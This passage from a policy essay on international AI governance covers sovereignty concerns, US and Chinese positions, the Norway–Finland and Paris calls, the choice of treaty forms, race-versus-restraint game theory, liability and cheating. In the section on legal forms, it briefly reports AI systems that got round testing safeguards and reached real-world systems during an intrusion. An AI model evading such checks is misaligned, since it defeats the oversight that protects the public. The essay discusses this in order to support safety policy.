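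Their doubt is a good reason to fund the ability to refuse a system as well as the ability to use one. This means giving money rather than vouchers for one company's products, paying local salaries, and letting the recipient choose its tools. A donor can check for dependence by asking the regional centre to repeat one of its tests with another supplier's software. If it cannot, the grant has paid for a product without building the centre's own ability to test systems.

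### The sovereignty objection

Governments may object that all this lets outsiders decide what a state is capable of, call its officials at night and attach conditions to its money. Many former colonies have experienced aid programmes that worked this way. These governments may also have had no part in writing the rules. The UN panel found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance (Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026)). Gill warned that states with little capacity may have to either adopt dominant rules that do not fit them or lose access to trade and data.

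A state without testers already depends on outsiders, because it has to rely on what a foreign developer or government says about a model. Graduated duties can reduce that dependence if the state keeps the decisions that matter to it. Corvana would sort its own duties, as members of the trade agreement do, vote in the regional centre, and decide which models its hospitals may use. According to Xinhua, Mottley said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, but a country that cannot test a model has little basis for setting those terms.

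The South Centre wants states to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource. Foreign developers could use the medical cases that Corvana's doctors write for testing as free training material. The states should own those cases jointly, and a developer should have to send its model to the testing centre rather than receive a copy of the questions.

This does not fully answer the objection, because drills and reviews are still a mild intrusion, and a poor state that needs the money is not entirely free to refuse them. The agreement can limit the intrusion by testing only results, such as whether someone answers the phone, and letting each state organise its own offices. It should also apply the same drills to the United States and China. Sovereignty is a weaker argument against the first-year duties, because a state that ignores an attack from its territory harms neighbours that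 are also sovereign.

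## Choosing a legal form and getting states to join

Limits, warnings and graduated duties protect people only once governments accept them. Governments are interested in AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The obstacle is that they disagree about who should write the rules and what they would get in return for accepting them.

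### What the governments want

The United States will discuss AI safety with other states but won't let an international body make decisions about it. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports. He repeated the objection there a year later. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

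The United States argues, with some force, that countries should keep control over their own AI policies. Most leading developers are American, so a rule passed by a majority of UN members would mainly bind companies in one country, whose voters could not remove the governments that wrote it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also complained that international bodies had proposed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their work. Developers may also have to follow a bad rule for years if the institution that made it is slow to fix it. These objections still leave room for a narrow agreement. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

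China wants the UN to lead on AI governance. Ambassador Li Song called the UN the "main channel" for it in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Envoy* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) reports Ma's argument that states urgently need a consensus to ensure AI is "for good and for all". On 8 December 2026, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a broadly agreed global framework to keep AI safe, reliable and under control, as ABC Nyheter's *Kina støtter internasjonal KI-regulering* (2026) reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just backed a global pause on condition that China took part.

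China has the same vote as any other state in the UN General Assembly but is not a member of the G7. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so limits drafted in Washington or Brussels can look to Beijing like another way to keep China behind. China has also built its own partnerships, including the World AI Cooperation Organisation and a group of UN members interested in AI capacity-building. China's UN ambassador told that group that governance must keep pace with the times (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). The weakness of China's position is that a framework based on broad agreement can give every large state a veto, so a government that wanted no binding limits could support such a framework without having to accept any.

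Norway, Finland and France don't want to wait for the two powers to agree. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of their products, governments would step in (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). States that buy AI models are exposed to the danger and can at least agree on what they will ask of suppliers. The United Kingdom agreed in November to deepen its cooperation with Norway on AI (UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

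Many developing states give priority to access to AI and a voice in decisions about it. A country with few doctors loses more than a rich one if a rule delays a useful medical model, and a state that had no part in writing a rule can't be sure the rule covers its languages or hospitals. Zambia gave a similar reason when it abstained on the Russian draft resolution. These governments don't oppose limits as such. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the Norway–Finland call, which warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

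### The two calls of autumn 2026

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched the Norway–Finland call on 21 September 2026. The full text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

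The proposed institution would fill several gaps in existing arrangements, but states have promised only to explore it. A "mandatory" test that a company writes into its own protocol is also a weak safeguard, because the company can change the protocol. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the call had no real power (Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

The launch list included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. France was also missing (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). A day later, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and by 20 November the count had reached 32.

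France hosted its own meeting on 9 November, with around 50 participants in Paris and online. French President Emmanuel Macron said the participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Unlike the Norway–Finland call, the resulting Paris Call has developers among its signatories and contains commitments by those who signed it.

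The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters for research automation, where the danger may come before any release. Developers make a weaker promise on independent testing, which they support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also commit to sharing information and early warnings about incidents, but they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so Barbados would still not know whom to contact.

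The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, has the most recent official list of names. It includes nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent. An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. By the Bridgetown summit, the totals had risen to 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

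The wording also changed. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The French safety group CeSIA still said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither version sets a penalty for signatories that break their commitments.

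### Six legal forms

States could put the same duty into several kinds of agreement.

| Form | Speed | Does it cover the states that host frontier developers? | Enforcement | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Usually years | Only if they ratify it | Potentially strong, with inspectors and penalties | Each party has a vote, though large states have more influence |
| Framework convention with later protocols | A few years, then more for each protocol | More likely at first, because the early duties are light | Weak until a protocol adds it | Good if protocols include money and extra time for poor states |
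| Non-binding framework | Months | Most likely to include both powers | Reputation and national law | Open to all, but weak states can't hold strong ones to it |
| Club of willing states | Months | Only through pressure on their companies | Strong if members control a large market | Outsiders face rules they did not write |
| Bilateral deal | Weeks or months | Yes, if the two are the United States and China | Each side can retaliate | Everyone else is left out |
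| Text prepared for a crisis | Slow to prepare, fast to adopt | A shock may bring them in | Whatever the drafters included | Depends on who took part in the drafting |

A binding treaty can fail to take effect if it requires ratification by specific states. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, so it is still not in force. In the United States, ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

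In a framework convention, states agree on aims, institutions and a procedure, then add specific limits in protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without such cooperation. The form has a mixed record. States adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol 30 months later. The 1992 climate convention took more than five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. AI has few frontier developers but, unlike ozone-depleting chemicals, no substitute, so the prospects for an AI convention probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

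Non-binding rules can be effective when markets penalize countries that don't follow them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, issues recommendations that are not binding under any treaty. But it also publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries as riskier. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, but it has only about 40 members, so most of those jurisdictions have little say in the rules.

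No other legal form could reach as many frontier developers as quickly as a US–China deal. Such a deal would cover about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's count of the largest AI clusters, and the two governments announced their incident channel during a single state visit.

The nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are the best precedent for preparing a text in advance. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting accidents, but few states paid much attention to them. After Chernobyl, negotiators used the guidelines as a basis and drafted the two conventions in about four weeks. An AI agreement adopted only after a disaster cannot prevent that disaster, but a near miss could trigger adoption instead. The Norway–Finland call came two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its opening refers to AI systems that got round testing safeguards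 and into real-world systems.

States can combine these forms. A short binding convention would suit the duty to warn, which takes little effort to meet, rarely changes and helps every party. Test methods go out of date too quickly for a treaty and belong in a non-binding standard, such as the framework that Guterres wants by November 2027. Limits on what developers may do are the hardest to agree on, but states could draft them now as protocols and adopt them when the evidence or a near miss creates support.

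### When restraint pays

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold their developers back until safety tests are complete or let them race ahead. In the invented numbers below, higher is better and state A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that fully trusts its rival still gains by breaking its own promise.

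Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 20 units. That is an average loss of 2 units for each state.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because −1 is better than −2. Each state would hold back if it were sure the other would, which makes this an assurance game.

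How sure a state has to be depends on the danger. Let *q* be the chance, in A's view, that B will hold back, and *x* the average loss that a race causes each side. Holding back is better for A when

*qx* > 1.

With an average loss of 2, A has to be more than 50% sure of B. If the chance of disaster were 20%, the average loss would be 4 and A would only have to be more than 25% sure. If the chance were below 5%, the average loss would be less than 1 and no amount of trust would be enough.

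Penalties can make up for a lack of trust. If a state that races expects to lose *f* units in penalties, the condition becomes *qx* + *f* > 1. Suppose inspectors catch half of all violations and the penalty for each one caught is 1.2 units, so that *f* is 0.6. With the 10% chance of disaster, A would then need to be only a little over 20% sure that B won't race.

For an agreement to work, both states have to believe in the danger. If A thinks the chance of disaster is only 2%, it will race whatever B does. B, knowing this, will race too, even if it believes the chance is 10%. Shared evidence about the risk can therefore help an agreement as much as inspections can. This is a good argument for the UN panel, even though it cannot make rules.

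### Which situation states are in

American officials often talk as if they were in the first situation. The title of the 2025 Action Plan begins with "Winning the Race", and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Companies have also kept building more capable models while their leaders warn about the danger, as people do when they expect their rivals to continue regardless.

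Other evidence points towards an assurance game. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and in 2024 each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In November 2024, their leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But none of these steps required either side to give up much. Statements such as Mao's, or an offer to pause if China does, are weak evidence too, because a state that intends to race also benefits from persuading its rival to hold back.

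Actions that require a sacrifice would be more informative. A government might let foreign inspectors into its developers' offices, or delay its own strongest model and let others confirm the delay. Neither power appears to have done either. The American order against Fable 5 in June 2026 did burden an American company, but it targeted foreign users, so a wish to keep an advantage explains it at least as well as a wish for restraint.

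The answer probably differs by type of harm. A state gains little from letting its companies sell models that help people start an epidemic, since the disease could spread back across its own border. Hacking is closer to the first table, because governments use hacking tools themselves and would have to give up something they value. Research automation is the hardest case, because a lead could be very valuable, so restraint depends on whether both governments think they might lose control of the result. A first agreement on biological weapons would therefore have better prospects than a general limit on capabilities. Amodei proposed such an agreement to the Security Council, and Trump's 2025 speech leaves room for one.

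### What could bring states in

Macron has proposed making market access conditional on compliance with safety rules. Developers that didn't comply would lose access even if their home state hadn't agreed to the rules. Trade rules helped earlier treaties in the same way. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did the same for some chemicals. American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the convention in 1997, partly because they stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out.

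Small states need at least one partner with a large market if they want developers to comply. Suppose compliance costs a developer $300 million a year and it earns $1 million a year in a country the size of Barbados. It would leave rather than comply, even if a hundred such countries acted together, because they would be worth only $100 million a year to it. It would comply to stay in a market the size of the EU, worth perhaps $2 billion a year.

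A condition on sales cannot reach a model that a developer uses only internally, or copies of open weights that people download for free. Developers may also withhold their models instead of complying. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. A government that shuts out a leading model deprives its own hospitals and companies of it, and may face retaliation, as the EU did when the US imposed entry bans after the fine on X. Trade law also limits such conditions, because a state generally has to treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike. This limit is useful, since a rule that applied equally to Mistral and OpenAI would be harder to dismiss as protectionism.

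Shared benefits work better for states that have no frontier developer. Members could get cheaper access to models, computing time and early security fixes in return for carrying out their duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar exchange, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. However, recipients might use the benefits for other purposes. India, which never joined that treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to a hosted model carries less of this risk than a gift of weights or chips because the supplier can withdraw it, but this also leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier.

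The United States could offer to ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, in place since October 2022, if China accepts inspections or common tests. The controls encourage compliance only if Beijing believes that complying will end them. If it expects them to stay whatever it does, it has a reason to build its own chips and ignore American conditions. Washington has already shown that it will bargain over chips. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The same concession could have secured some access for inspectors, but a government that sees chips mainly as a strategic advantage may not want to trade them for safety.

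### Making someone pay across borders

In the Paris Call, governments recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", and give legal certainty for AI companies as one reason. The Barbadian bank in the opening example has little legal certainty. It could sue in Barbados, but the developer's assets are in the United States, and no treaty between the two countries obliges an American court to enforce the judgment. If it sued in the United States, it would normally have to prove that the developer or its customer had been careless, and those companies hold the records it would need to do so.

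The 1972 convention on liability for space objects makes it much easier for victims to get compensation. A state that launches an object must pay for damage it causes on the ground in another country, whether or not anyone was careless, and the victim's government makes the claim. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar AI convention would let Barbados claim from the United States, which could then recover the money from the developer. Governments accepted those terms when there were about a hundred launches a year, nearly all of them their own. They would be more reluctant to accept liability for damage by millions of private AI agents, so the rule might have to cover only frontier models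 and grave harm.

Liability applies only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can make companies more careful. This fails when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected damage.

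Shipping law offers a partial remedy by requiring owners of large oil tankers to carry insurance and pay for spills regardless of fault, up to a cap. A fund financed by companies that receive oil pays some of the rest. Because insurers cover the owners' liability, they have a reason to inspect the ships. AI insurers could likewise require an independent test before covering a model. A similar cap for AI would attract host states because their companies would know the most they could owe. Victims would also get paid sooner. Payment cannot undo deaths, however, so liability can support testing and limits on AI but cannot replace them.

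### Incumbents, cheats and absent powers

Large companies can use safety rules against smaller rivals. A $2 million independent evaluation would add 0.2% to the cost of developing a $1 billion model, but 20% to the cost of developing a $10 million model. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for common standards therefore doesn't prove that the standards would be fair. States can limit the harm to smaller companies by exempting models with no dangerous abilities, scaling fees to a developer's size and keeping companies from writing the tests they have to pass.

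Governments worry that an agreement will treat states unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids nuclear weapons to every other member, which India has long called discriminatory. An agreement that froze AI capabilities at each country's present level would similarly favour the United States and China. It would be easier to defend an agreement that limits dangerous capabilities wherever they appear and places heavier duties on states that host frontier developers.

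States have historical grounds to fear that rivals will cheat. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but then secretly expanded its programme. The convention had no inspectors who could have found out. An AI agreement should therefore start with steps that outsiders can check, such as records of training runs. It should also limit what a cheat can gain before anyone notices. If AI capabilities double every four months while the honest side stands still, a cheat would be about 1.4 times as capable as the honest side if discovered after two months, and 8 times as capable if discovered after a year. A pause should lapse automatically if inspectors lose access, so that nobody has to keep holding back on trust alone.

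A pact without the United States and China could not stop a dangerous training run in either country. It could still set up a warning network, help members protect their hospitals, and set conditions for the models they buy. Rules can also influence states that reject them. Although the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, trade in these mines almost ended and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. But in 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, five members decided to leave the treaty, including Finland, one of the two countries behind the call on frontier models.

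The agreement could avoid the test-ban treaty's problem by letting its parts take effect under different conditions. The duty to warn could begin once 20 states had ratified it. A protocol limiting what frontier developers may do could begin only when both the United States and China had joined. Either country could then ratify the protocol first without having to limit its own developers before the other did. Both would need that assurance if they are in the situation shown in the second table.
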